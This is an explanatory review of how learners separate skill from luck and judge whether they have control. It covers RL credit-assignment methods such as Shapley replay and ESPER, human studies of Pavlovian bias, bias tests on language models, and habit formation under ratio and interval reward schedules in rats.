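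COCOA, which Meulemans and colleagues published in 2023, measures how much an action raised the chance of the reward that followed. Li and colleagues give its formula as the chance of the reward after the action, divided by its chance under the policy, minus 1. Pressing the noisy lever gets a value of 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6. The reward of 1 arrives on half of the trials, so the average credit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as the advantage.

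In SkillLuck, these methods have trouble evaluating the first action. Both branches end in the same observation, so a hindsight ratio based on the final state can't distinguish them. COCOA gives the first action a score of zero because a reward is equally likely on either branch. The counterfactual baseline can account for the coin when evaluating the last action but not the first, because the presence of a coin reveals which branch the agent chose.

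### Replaying the episode with different actions

Li and colleagues argue that these methods fail because they evaluate one action at a time, without accounting for how it combines with later ones. Their alternative uses a simulator to replay an episode with some of the agent's actions replaced, and credits those actions according to how the return changes.

Each replay starts from the original starting state, with a chosen set of actions marked for replacement. It then follows these rules:

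- At a marked step, the simulator draws a new action from a baseline policy. During training this is the agent's own current policy, so the new action may turn out to be the same as the old one.
- At an unmarked step, it repeats the original action if the replay is in the same state as the original episode, and otherwise draws one from the agent's policy.
- If both the state and the action match the original, it repeats the original reward and next state. Otherwise it draws new ones.

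Luck stays fixed as long as the replay follows the original episode. If a coin toss adds to the return before the agent acts, the original and the replay contain the same toss, so the difference between their returns shows only the effect of the action. Once the replay leaves the original path, new randomness enters and luck cancels out less completely.

To divide the credit, the method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. It replaces the actions one after another, records how much the expected return falls with each replacement, and averages this over all possible orders. In SkillLuck only two actions matter, so the calculation is short. Take the episode in which a random agent chose the skill branch, took the right last action and earned 1:

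- Replacing only the last action gives 0.5 on average.
- Replacing only the first gives 0.75. Half the time the new action is the same and the replay earns 1 again, and half the time it leads to the coin, which is worth 0.5.
- Replacing both gives 0.5.

If the first action is replaced first, each replacement lowers the reward by 0.25. If the last action is replaced first, the reward falls by 0.5, and replacing the first action then doesn't change it. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.125 to the first action and 0.375 to the last. The same calculation for the other episodes gives the rest of the table.

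| Episode | Return | Credit to first action | Credit to last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill branch, wrong last action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, heads | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, tails | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Li and colleagues set four criteria for credit and argue that their method meets all of them:

- *Admissibility*: an action with no effect on the outcome gets no credit.
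- *Power*: an action with an effect gets some.
- *Normality*: when two actions have the same effect, the one that departs more from what the baseline policy would usually do gets more credit.
- *Effect scaling*: against the same baseline, a larger effect earns more credit.

The last action on the luck branch gets zero credit, as admissibility requires. Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs gives the first action more credit on the skill trajectory than on the luck trajectory. In this example, that is true when we average over the coin flip, which gives the first action 0.125 on the skill trajectory and 0 on the luck trajectory. In a single lucky win, though, the first action gets 0.25, twice as much as in the skilful win, because the replay keeps the coin at heads and entering the luck branch was therefore a good choice in hindsight. Holding luck fixed removes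 it from the comparison between later actions, but it also gives the agent credit for entering a branch where it happened to get lucky.

The first action's credit averages to zero on both branches, just as its advantage does. So a random agent can't learn from Shapley credit which branch to prefer either. Shapley credit can be less noisy, though, particularly in long episodes where most actions have no effect.

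The credits in an episode add up to its return minus a baseline, which is the expected return of a replay with every action replaced. Li and colleagues use this to argue that training on the credits leads to the same best policy as training on the original rewards. The argument works if the baseline stays fixed during each update and every action's update uses the episode's total credit. An action's own credit can be smaller than its advantage. For example, the correct last action on the skill branch has an advantage of 0.5 but a credit of 0.375, because some of the credit for the win goes to the choice of branch.

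### How well does Shapley credit work?

An episode of 100 actions has about 10³⁰ possible sets of replacements, so the algorithm samples them. Each replay updates the credit estimates for all the actions at once, and Li and colleagues used one replay per episode in most of their training experiments. They combined the credits with PPO, the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier, and with a memory that replays stretches of past episodes where actions had large credits.

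In a task called Fork, each episode lasts 100 steps, but only the first action matters. It sets the mean of the final reward to 1 or 0. Every reward also has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the new method always learned the right action, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, succeeded in about 58% of runs and ordinary PPO in about 5%. The new method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each episode used twice as many simulated steps because of the replay, so it needed about half as many steps in total.

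In SkillLuck itself, also with 100 steps, several older methods did as well as the new one or better when the rewards had no added noise. With added noise of standard deviation 3, the new method beat all of them, while REINFORCE and PPO both failed. Li and colleagues ran each condition 50 times and counted a run as successful only if the agent chose the best action wherever its choice mattered more than 90% of the time, for 200 episodes in a row.

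The third task, Combinatorial Lock, tests delay instead of luck. At each step the agent can continue for no reward or stop and take a reward worth slightly less than half the final prize. Every run began with one successful episode in memory, so the agent only had to learn from a known success. Only the new method got beyond 10 steps, and all the older methods had failed by 15. The new method also got worse on the longest chains, where a replay with random replacements almost never reaches the end. It needed both the credits and the prioritised memory, since it failed with the credits and an ordinary memory, and PPO failed with a prioritised memory. It also used 16 replays per episode on this task, and had no advantage when measured by total simulated steps.

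The choice of baseline policy can greatly change how much credit each step gets. In a small maze, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. Compared with random behaviour, all 13 steps get similar credit, since the agent needed every one of them. Compared with a policy that already walks towards the goal but ignores keys and walls, the steps after the door get almost none. Both results are correct, because credit measures what the agent did better than the chosen baseline.

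All these environments are small enough to list every state, and the maze has only 400. Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work. Their method also needs a simulator that can run alternative versions of an episode, which a robot in a kitchen or a trader in a real market doesn't have. An algorithm could avoid this need by inferring the hidden influences from the episode itself. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such an algorithm in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*. It closed the whole gap between a standard agent and their "oracle" benchmark, but they too tested it in environments they had built for the purpose.

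### Imitating the lucky

Some methods skip credit assignment and imitate whatever happened in successful episodes. The best-known example, Decision Transformer (2021), learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the return that the episode went on to earn. Given a high target return, it outputs the actions that usually went with such a return in the recordings.

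This can go badly wrong when returns depend on luck. Suppose a safe option always gives a return of 0.8, and a gamble gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The records contain equal numbers of each. Every episode with a return of 1 is a gamble, so a model asked for a return of 1 always gambles and gets 0.5 on average. If asked for 0.8, it would choose the safe option and get 0.8 every time. More data doesn't help, because the model already matches the records perfectly.

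Separating skill from luck leads to the opposite conclusion about the same episodes. For an agent that chooses at random, V is 0.65 and the gamble has an advantage of −0.15, so gambling is worse than the agent's average choice. A winning gamble returns 0.65 − 0.15 + 0.5 = 1, where the 0.5 is luck. Selecting the episodes with the highest returns selects for this luck, which the agent can't repeat at will.

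*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed this failure in practice. The paper pointed out that most benchmarks for these methods had hidden the problem because they were deterministic or nearly so. It introduced three tasks with real randomness, each with a best possible average score of 1, and compared Decision Transformer on them with CQL, an established method that estimates action values, and with ESPER, the paper's own remedy.

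| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

In the gambling task, one action always gave a reward of 1, while another sometimes gave 1 but lost 2.5 on average. An imitator asked for a return of 1 takes the losing gamble a third of the time. Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain because it is at most 0.2 in the paper's text but 0.8 in the table. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, increasing the data from 5% to all 5 million frames didn't improve Decision Transformer's performance.

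Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, a model trained by this kind of imitation can reliably achieve the goal it is given if and only if knowing the goal would not help predict the environment's random events. Choosing the gamble is a goal that meets this condition, but getting a return of 1 is not, because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

ESPER applies the result in three steps. First, it learns to sort the recorded episodes into groups so that an episode's group reveals as little as possible about how chance events turned out. Second, it labels every episode with its group's average return. Third, it trains the imitator on these labels. In the example, winning and losing gambles would both be labeled 0.5 and safe episodes 0.8, so asking the imitator for the highest return would produce the safe choice.

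In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object that ESPER guards against random changes of state but not random rewards, and that it can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return. Their method replaces the return with a learned code for what the agent went on to do. The code may contain information about future actions, but it must add none about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide. A second model averages over luck by estimating the average return for each code. To choose the best actions, the program samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

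One experiment by Yang and colleagues tests a simpler form of imitation, which copies only the episodes that earned a reward. The agent chooses between two slot-machine arms that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, but the recorded agent pulled the better arm only 10% of the time. Rewarded pulls of the better arm make up 0.1 × 0.9 of the records, the same share as rewarded pulls of the worse arm (0.9 × 0.1). The imitator therefore picks each arm half the time and earns 0.5 per pull on average, compared with 0.18 for the recorded agent and 0.9 for always pulling the better arm. In tests with 1,000 recorded pulls, both this method and conditioning on a reward of 1 chose the two arms about equally often, while Yang and colleagues' own method came close to the best possible score.

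They found a similar pattern in FrozenLake, a grid where the agent often slips sideways. When the records were fairly good, their method and Decision Transformer performed about the same. When most of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer did little better than copying the records without any target, while their method still learned a reasonable policy.

Their guarantee assumes that rewards and events in the records follow the same probabilities the agent will face. Records of human decisions can break this assumption. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of doctors who choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is seriously ill. Such patients do worse whatever treatment they get, so aggressive treatment looks harmful in the records even if it helps. Separating actions from later luck doesn't correct for this, because the hidden illness influenced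 the action.

Return-conditioned imitation still has the original fault unless a correction is added. In their 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues judged that Decision Transformer met none of their four criteria.

The slot-machine result also matters for language models, which are often trained by sampling many answers, keeping the successful ones and fine-tuning on those. Suppose a model guesses on half of its attempts at a multiple-choice question and is right 25% of the time, and on the other half works through the problem and is right 75% of the time. A quarter of its successful answers are then guesses, so fine-tuning on them would teach it to guess a quarter of the time, down from half. A second round of sampling and fine-tuning would cut guessing to 10%. These figures are calculated rather than experimental, but they suggest that repeated filtering slowly reduces reliance on luck when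 the better method also succeeds more often. Filtering would not help with the choice between 0.8 and the gamble. If only a return of 1 counts as success, the safe option never enters the training data, and every round teaches the agent to gamble.

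## How do learners work out whether they have control, and what do they change?

Besides assigning credit to single actions, a learner can estimate whether its actions affect the reward at all in a given situation. If they don't, it gains nothing from learning a separate value for each action, and a simpler rule may work better. Most of the evidence on how learners judge this comes from people, and much of it depends on how well mathematical models fit their choices.

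### Two predictors of reward

Psychologists distinguish between learning what a situation predicts (Pavlovian learning) and learning what an action causes (instrumental learning). Pavlovian learning triggers built-in responses, so animals tend to approach whatever predicts a reward and hold back from whatever predicts a punishment, even when this works against them. In a 1986 experiment by Hershberger, newborn chicks struggled to learn to walk away from a cup of food, which was the only way to get it because the cup moved away as they approached.

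Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, treat the two kinds of learning as rival predictors of reward. Their model gives more influence to whichever has predicted better so far. It works in five steps:

1. The Pavlovian predictor keeps one estimate of the chance of reward for each situation. The instrumental predictor keeps one for each action in each situation. Both move their estimates towards each new outcome, in smaller steps as evidence builds up.
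2. After each trial, the model compares the probabilities that the two predictors had given to what happened. It adds log(Pavlovian probability / instrumental probability) to a running total, L.
3. It turns L into w = 1/(1 + e^−L), the probability that the reward is uncontrollable.
4. It values each action at w × (Pavlovian value) + (1 − w) × (instrumental value). The instrumental value is the estimated chance of reward for that action. The Pavlovian value is the estimate for the whole situation if the action is to do something, and zero if it is to do nothing.
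5. It usually picks the action with the higher value, with some randomness.

Step 4 produces the bias. When w is high, a promising situation makes the learner act, whether or not acting helps.

Suppose a learner faces an unfamiliar lever and both predictors start with an estimate of 0.5. Dorfman and Gershman set L to 0.5 at the start, which makes w 0.62. The learner presses and gets a reward. Both predictors had given this the same probability, so L doesn't change. With a uniform prior over reward probabilities, the estimates for the situation and for pressing rise to 2/3, while the estimate for not pressing stays at 1/2. On the next trial, the learner doesn't press but still gets a reward. The Pavlovian predictor had given this a probability of 2/3 and the instrumental predictor 1/2, so w rises to 0.69. Without a reward, w would have fallen to 0.52.

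### Why the simpler predictor wins without control

The instrumental predictor can represent anything the Pavlovian one can, because it can give every action the same value. But if actions make no difference, it has to learn that value separately for each action from only part of the data, so its estimates are noisier and its predictions slightly worse. The comparison reflects this automatically because it scores each prediction before the predictor learns from the outcome.

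The table shows how the odds change for two of the levers described earlier, starting from even odds and assuming that rewards arrive exactly as often as expected.

| Lever | Trials of each action | Rewards after pressing | Rewards after not pressing | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.7 to 1 for the Pavlovian predictor |
| Coin-flip | 200 | 100 | 100 | 8 to 1 for the Pavlovian predictor |
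| Noisy | 20 | 16 | 4 | 550 to 1 for the instrumental predictor |

A learner of this kind can detect control much faster than it can rule it out. Dorfman and Gershman write that the instrumental predictor always wins with enough data, but this is true only if actions have at least a slight effect. If they have none, the odds keep moving slowly against that predictor, as the coin-flip rows show.

### How large is the bias in people?

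Dorfman and Gershman tested the model online with a game in which participants saw one of three coloured squares and either pressed the space bar or didn't. Pressing earned a small bonus 75% of the time for one square, and not pressing earned it 75% of the time for another. The third square was a decoy, the only one that differed between conditions. Under high control, pressing for the decoy earned the bonus 80% of the time. Under low control, pressing earned it 50% of the time, and neither response was better.

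The measure of Pavlovian bias was accuracy on the square that called for pressing minus accuracy on the square that called for holding back. A purely instrumental learner should score zero. In the first experiment, with 185 people split between the conditions, the bias was 0.31 standard deviations larger under low control. In the second, 129 people went through both conditions, and the difference was 0.18. Both effects were small and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a general habit of pressing would have made the bias larger under high control, because the high-control decoy rewarded pressing more often.

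The analysis excluded about 30% of recruits because they chose wrongly on at least half of all trials or did very badly in one condition. Someone with a strong urge to press would do badly on the square that required not pressing, so this rule may have removed some of the most biased participants.

Model fits gave stronger support. In both experiments, a model in which w changed with experience fit better than one with a constant w, with a probability above 0.99 that it described more people. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) applied the same models to two older data sets. The model with a changing w again fit better, but the probability was only above 0.7. The paper also reported that a brain rhythm over the frontal cortex weakened as the model's estimate of control fell. In another frontal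 region, activity rose as estimated control fell, the reverse of what most earlier studies had suggested.

In *Adolescents flexibly adapt action selection based on controllability inferences*, Raab, Goldway and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test, with one condition that removed control from every cue. Ninety people aged 8 to 27 played for tickets. With control, the correct response brought the better outcome 80% of the time. Without it, each outcome came half the time whatever participants did. Pavlovian bias was greater without control overall, but within age groups the difference was significant only for those aged 13 to 17, and direct comparisons between the age groups did not survive correction for multiple tests. The effect in adults is therefore less certain than the model's good fit suggests.

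### Actors and spectators

In Dorfman and Gershman's model, the learner judges control from rewards, but Ligneul and colleagues used a task without rewards. In this task, described earlier, the colour participants chose only sometimes determined which shape came next. Every so often, participants had to predict which shape would follow one colour and then which would follow another. Anyone who believed the colour affected the shape should give two different answers, so the experimenters could measure belief in control without asking about it.

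Their algorithm runs an "actor" model, which takes the chosen colour into account, alongside a "spectator" model, which ignores it. After each move, it takes the probability the actor model gave to the shape that appeared and subtracts the probability the spectator model gave to it. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, the difference of 0.4 is evidence of control. The algorithm keeps a running average of these differences and relies mainly on the actor model once the average passes a threshold.

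The spectator model keeps a learner from mistaking correlation for control. A weather forecaster's statements correlate with the weather that follows, but only because both depend on earlier weather. A spectator model with access to the earlier weather can already predict the rain, so adding the forecaster's statement barely improves the prediction.

Among 50 participants, the algorithm correctly predicted whether the two answers would differ 72.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for an actor model alone. People also took longer over their next choice after a surprise under either model, and each kind of surprise had its own effect, which suggests that they were keeping track of both models. People who had just received electric shocks they couldn't avoid needed more evidence before they relied on the actor model.

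The two approaches can give different results for the same situation. Suppose someone can choose between two rooms, each with a lever that gives a reward at random half the time. They control which room they enter but not how much reward they get. Ligneul and colleagues' algorithm would detect control here, but Dorfman and Gershman's would not.

### Uncertainty as a stand-in for control

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Bayesian comparison because its weight swings considerably during a task even when the true degree of control stays the same. The paper replaces it with a running average of the size of recent prediction errors. Pavlovian influence rises when outcomes keep surprising the learner and falls as they become predictable. This method needs no second predictor for comparison, and it works in tasks with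 many steps.

The model's Pavlovian system learns only about punishment and always favours withdrawal. In a simulated grid with a goal and several painful squares, a fixed Pavlovian weight of 0.5 kept the agent fairly safe but slow. At 0.9, the agent avoided pain so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal, and it did badly on both safety and speed. With the flexible weight, the agent was nearly as safe as at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. The flexible weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because one move in ten went astray at random, which kept producing surprises.

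Mahajan and colleagues then tested 28 people in virtual reality. Participants tried to avoid a painful shock by either touching a jellyfish or pulling their hand back. During the first half of the session, two of the four kinds of jellyfish gave a shock half the time, whatever participants did. After that, the correct response avoided the shock 80% of the time. The model with a flexible weight fitted participants' choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight, but direct measures of bias in the same data showed no significant effect. Uncertainty only fell during the session, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. And because this comparison was with a fixed weight, it doesn't show that the new rule describes people better than the Bayesian one.

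Surprise is also an imperfect guide to control. At the earlier lever that always delivers a reward, this rule would favour instrumental learning even though pressing makes no difference. At the noisy lever, it would keep Pavlovian influence high even though pressing does affect the reward. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, and they leave separating control from predictability to later work.

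### When control costs something

The models described so far treat control as a property of the situation. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2025), in *The resource elasticity of control*, point out that control often depends on how much money, time or effort a person can spend. They call control elastic if spending more increases it. For example, a cyclist who pedals harder gets more control over the length of the journey, whereas everyone who can pay the bus fare has the same choice of routes.

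In one experiment, 514 people played an online treasure hunt set on several planets. Players tried to reach a treasure worth 150 coins by boarding the right vehicle. One ticket cost 40 coins, two cost 60 and three cost 80, and each extra ticket gave another chance to board. Walking was free but led to the treasure only 20% of the time. On one planet a single ticket usually worked, on another players needed three for a good chance, and on another tickets rarely helped. Nobody told the players which planet they were on. They bought tickets more often where control was available, and bought more extra tickets only where they helped.

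A player could manage this by learning a separate success rate for one, two and three tickets. Alternatively, a player could infer elasticity by estimating the most control available and how many tickets it takes to get it. Each visit began with five free trips using three tickets, and these trips distinguish the two strategies. If three tickets keep failing, a player who learns separate rates should next try one or two, which haven't failed yet. A player who infers elasticity should give up, since fewer tickets can't do better than three. Most players gave up. On the low-control planets, players bought tickets on 47% of trips, close to the 49% for simulated players that inferred elasticity and well below the 63% for those that learned separate rates.

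Players who failed with three tickets but carried on tended to buy three again, perhaps to make sure that control really was out of reach before looking for a cheaper way to get it. The original model did not account for this habit, so Solomyak and colleagues changed the model to include it.

When control is elastic, a cautious learner who only ever buys one ticket may conclude that a planet is uncontrollable, even though three tickets would have worked. People can also misjudge elasticity without misjudging control. Players who expected to have control were hardly more likely than others to expect that extra spending would increase it. Those who overestimated elasticity tended to report a weaker sense of agency and more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but the journal rated the evidence for this clinical link as incomplete. It also rated the evidence that people infer elasticity through a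 distinct process as incomplete, but the evidence that they learn to respond to elasticity as solid.

### Good and bad news about one's own choices

Control may also change how much a learner takes from each outcome. A standard model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, moves the estimated value V of an option part of the way towards each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α sets how far an estimate moves toward each new outcome. To test whether people learn equally from good and bad news, researchers fit one rate, α⁺, to outcomes that were better than expected and another, α⁻, to outcomes that were worse.

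In 2020 Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues tested about a hundred people in four experiments, in which they sometimes chose freely and sometimes had to take an option the experimenters had picked. People gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones after free choices, but equal weight to both after forced ones, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris. The pattern didn't depend on whether rewards were common or rare, or on whether the choice meant pressing a button or leaving it alone, according to the paper's abstract, reposted as *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*.

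Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave similar tasks to Claude v1.3, a language model from 2023. Each prompt listed the results of earlier plays on slot machines and asked which machine to play next. The model had no further training, so it could learn only from the prompt. In a task with only free choices, the learning rates fitted to its choices were 0.87 for outcomes that were better than expected and 0.10 for those that were worse than expected. People had shown a weaker form of the same asymmetry in an earlier version of this task.

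Another task included forced choices, which the prompt described as someone else playing. After its own choices, the model's learning rate was 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. After the other player's choices, a single learning rate for both fitted best. In a further task, the prompt also showed what the unchosen machine would have paid. The model learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news, the reverse of the pattern for its own choices.

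The forced trials changed more than control, because another player made the choice and that player's points didn't count towards the model's total. The experiment can't show which of these differences removed the asymmetry, or whether the word "you" was enough to produce it.

### Can lopsided learning be rational?

Unequal learning rates distort what a learner believes. If a machine wins with probability p and the learner plays it many times, its estimate of that probability settles around

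pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻),

the point where upward and downward moves balance. With rates of 0.35 and 0.08, machines that win 10% and 40% of the time look as if they win 33% and 74% of the time. The gap between them grows from 30 percentage points to 42, which should make it easier to pick the better one. But machines that win 60% and 90% of the time look like 87% and 98%, and that gap shrinks to 11 points. The same bias can therefore help or hurt, depending on how generous the options are.

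Chambon and colleagues found that simulated learners performed better and more consistently when they favoured outcomes that confirmed their choices. Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to earn as much as possible across many slot-machine games with random win probabilities. They then froze the networks and tested them on new games. The networks did better than both Claude v1.3 and people. Their choices also showed all three patterns: more weight on good news about the chosen machine, more weight on bad news about the other one, and equal weights after forced choices. Since this kind of training tends to produce nearly optimal players, Schubert and colleagues concluded that the asymmetry can be a rational response to such tasks.

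A difficulty with this argument is that a win gives an ideal learner the same evidence about a machine whoever pulled the lever, and in these games such a learner could simply count wins and losses. If the trained networks are nearly optimal, their beliefs shouldn't depend on who was playing. The asymmetry may then come partly from fitting their choices with a model that has a few fixed learning rates. An ideal learner changes its estimates less as it gathers evidence, and it gathers most of its evidence on the machine it prefers. Late losses on that machine therefore barely change its estimate, and in a model with fixed rates this can look like a tendency to discount bad news.

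Studies of people face a similar problem, because someone who repeats choices out of habit will stay with an option after a loss, and so will someone who learns little from losses. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) warns that fitted learning rates may show a spurious bias if the model has no separate term for repetition. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran call the confusion between the two a "pervasive confound". The models Schubert and colleagues describe fitting have different numbers of learning rates but no term for repetition.

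*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that the language models it tested kept repeating their choices even when the options were equally good. Their learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal options and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one paid better. The analysis used the same rate for good and bad surprises, so it doesn't test whether the models learn more from one than the other, but this kind of repetition could look like such an asymmetry.

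Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that language models explored substantially more when rewards were negative than when they were equivalent but positive. They attribute this to the reward scales common in the text the models learned from. In a task like this, adding the same amount to every reward would not change the choices of an ideal learner that knew the scale. The Claude v1.3 results therefore come from one early model under particular wording and payoffs, and are a poor guide to how current models treat outcomes they chose.

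### Seeing an effect where there is none

People often believe, as Jenkins and Ward's participants did, that their actions affect an outcome when they don't. Psychologists call this the illusion of control, after the title of a 1975 paper by Ellen Langer. The broader mistake of seeing a cause where there is none is called the illusion of causality.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested three models from 2024 for the broader illusion. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, each showing who took a treatment and who recovered. In every list, the treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate. They prompted each model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective).

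| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Some of the lists named real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, but ratings were no lower for invented diseases and drugs, and if anything slightly higher, so prior knowledge of the treatments doesn't explain why the models gave ratings above zero. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a reluctance to use the ends of the scale might explain part of the result, though this would account for a rating of 5 or 10 better than for one of 75. They had no human participants for comparison and did not prompt the models to reason step by step, which might have led the models simply to work out the two recovery rates.

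A model that reads a list of patients is also judging someone else's actions, so it is a spectator in Ligneul and colleagues' sense. To test a model for an illusion of control, researchers would need to let it act, reward it equally often whatever it did, and then ask it how much difference its actions had made.

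## Why do some reward schedules produce habits?

How much difference an action makes can depend on how often the agent already performs it. A rat that presses a lever twice as fast may earn twice as much food or almost no more, depending on the schedule, which is psychologists' term for the rule that determines which presses produce food. Two common schedules can give a rat similar amounts of food but very different amounts of control over it. Rats trained on one usually press less once they no longer want the food, while rats trained on the other often keep pressing as before.

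### What faster pressing earns

On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of earning a reward, or a reward comes after a set number of presses. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time, and the next press collects it. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) compares the ratio schedule to foraging from a source that never runs out, and the interval schedule to collecting nectar, which flowers take time to replace.

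A feedback function gives the reward rate Y for each response rate B. For a ratio schedule it is a straight line, Y = nB, where n is the chance of reward per press. For an interval schedule, a widely accepted form is

Y = B / (tB + a),

where t is the average interval and a depends on how the animal spaces its presses. If the presses come at random moments, a is 1. A reward then takes t minutes on average to become available and waits another 1/B minutes for a press, so one reward arrives every t + 1/B minutes. The table compares a ratio schedule that pays once per 20 presses with a one-minute interval schedule, for which Y = B/(B + 1).

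| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, ratio | Rewards per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.98 |

A rat that presses 20 times a minute gets a reward for about one press in 20 on either schedule. But one more press per minute adds 0.05 rewards on the ratio schedule and only about 0.002 on the interval schedule, because the next press would usually have collected any reward that the extra press collects. The interval schedule still gives the rat control in a broader sense, since a rat that never presses gets nothing, but pressing faster brings in very little more.

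The schedules also differ in how pausing affects the chance of reward. On the one-minute interval schedule, if rewards become available at random times, a press has a 5% chance of being rewarded 3 seconds after the previous press and a 39% chance after 30 seconds. On the ratio schedule, the chance is 5% however long the rat waits. Interval schedules therefore favour slow pressing, which could affect behaviour separately from the shape of the feedback function.

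### Making the reward unwanted

A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because it has come to press whenever it is near the lever. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. The two look the same until the food loses its value, so in the outcome devaluation test, the experimenter makes the food unwanted and then checks whether the rat presses less, without delivering any food during the check.

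Perez and Dickinson illustrate the test with an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind and others ill after they ate the free kind, until the rats refused to eat that kind. When the lever returned, pressing it delivered no pellets. The rats that refused the earned kind pressed the lever less than those that refused the free kind.

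Both groups had been ill and had stopped liking one food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because they received no pellets. They must have learned in training that pressing produced a particular pellet, then combined that with what they later learned about the pellet.

Earlier attempts to find this effect had all failed. Those experiments had used interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule.

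### Matching the rewards

Rats on ratio schedules usually press faster than rats on interval schedules, so the two groups can differ in how often they get food and how likely each press is to produce it. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams used yoking to separate the effects of these differences from those of the schedule itself. Their yoking was looser than the kind described earlier, because every rat still had to press for its food and one rat's results only set the terms of another's schedule.

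In the first comparison, the leading rats worked on an interval schedule, and each partner worked on a ratio schedule with the same chance of reward per press. In the second, the leading rats worked on a ratio schedule, and their partners worked on an interval schedule that supplied food at the same rate. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones.

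The interval-trained rats in the second comparison pressed more slowly for the same amount of food, so each press was more likely to earn food, yet only they formed a habit. So neither the chance of reward per press nor the rate of reward can explain the difference between the schedules.

Several laboratories have since found the same difference in mice. *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* (2012) describes 14 days of training that ended with either one reward per 20 presses on average or one per 60 seconds, much like the two schedules in the table. Only the ratio-trained mice were sensitive to devaluation. *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* (2013) used both schedules in each mouse, so each animal could serve as its own comparison. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (2018), mice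 worked two levers, one on each schedule, and their pressing and reward rates did not differ between the levers.

People also respond to the difference between ratio and interval schedules. In a 2001 experiment by Reed, participants pressed a space bar in an imaginary investment task. They judged that pressing had more effect on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule, whether the schedules were matched on the chance of reward per press or on the reward rate. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (Pérez, 2020) found that people pressed faster on ratio schedules under both kinds of matching. Neither experiment used devaluation, so neither shows that interval schedules produce habits in people.

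### A correlation held in memory

Perez and Dickinson explain the difference with two systems whose strengths add together. The goal-directed system divides time into 20-second samples, keeps the last 20 in memory, and calculates the correlation between the number of presses and the number of rewards across them. Its strength, g, combines the latest correlation with the average of earlier ones.

The second system learns habits from rewards that closely follow a press. Its strength, h, changes after every press:

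- after a rewarded press, h rises by α⁺ × [1 − (h + g)];
- after an unrewarded press, h falls by α⁻ × (h + g).

The learning rate for unrewarded presses, α⁻, is smaller than the rate for rewarded ones, α⁺, because most presses on these schedules go unrewarded and would otherwise erase the habit. The chance of pressing increases with I × g + h, where g is the goal-directed part, h is the habit, and I is 1 if the animal wants the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Devaluing the outcome sets I to 0, which removes the goal-directed part and leaves the habit.

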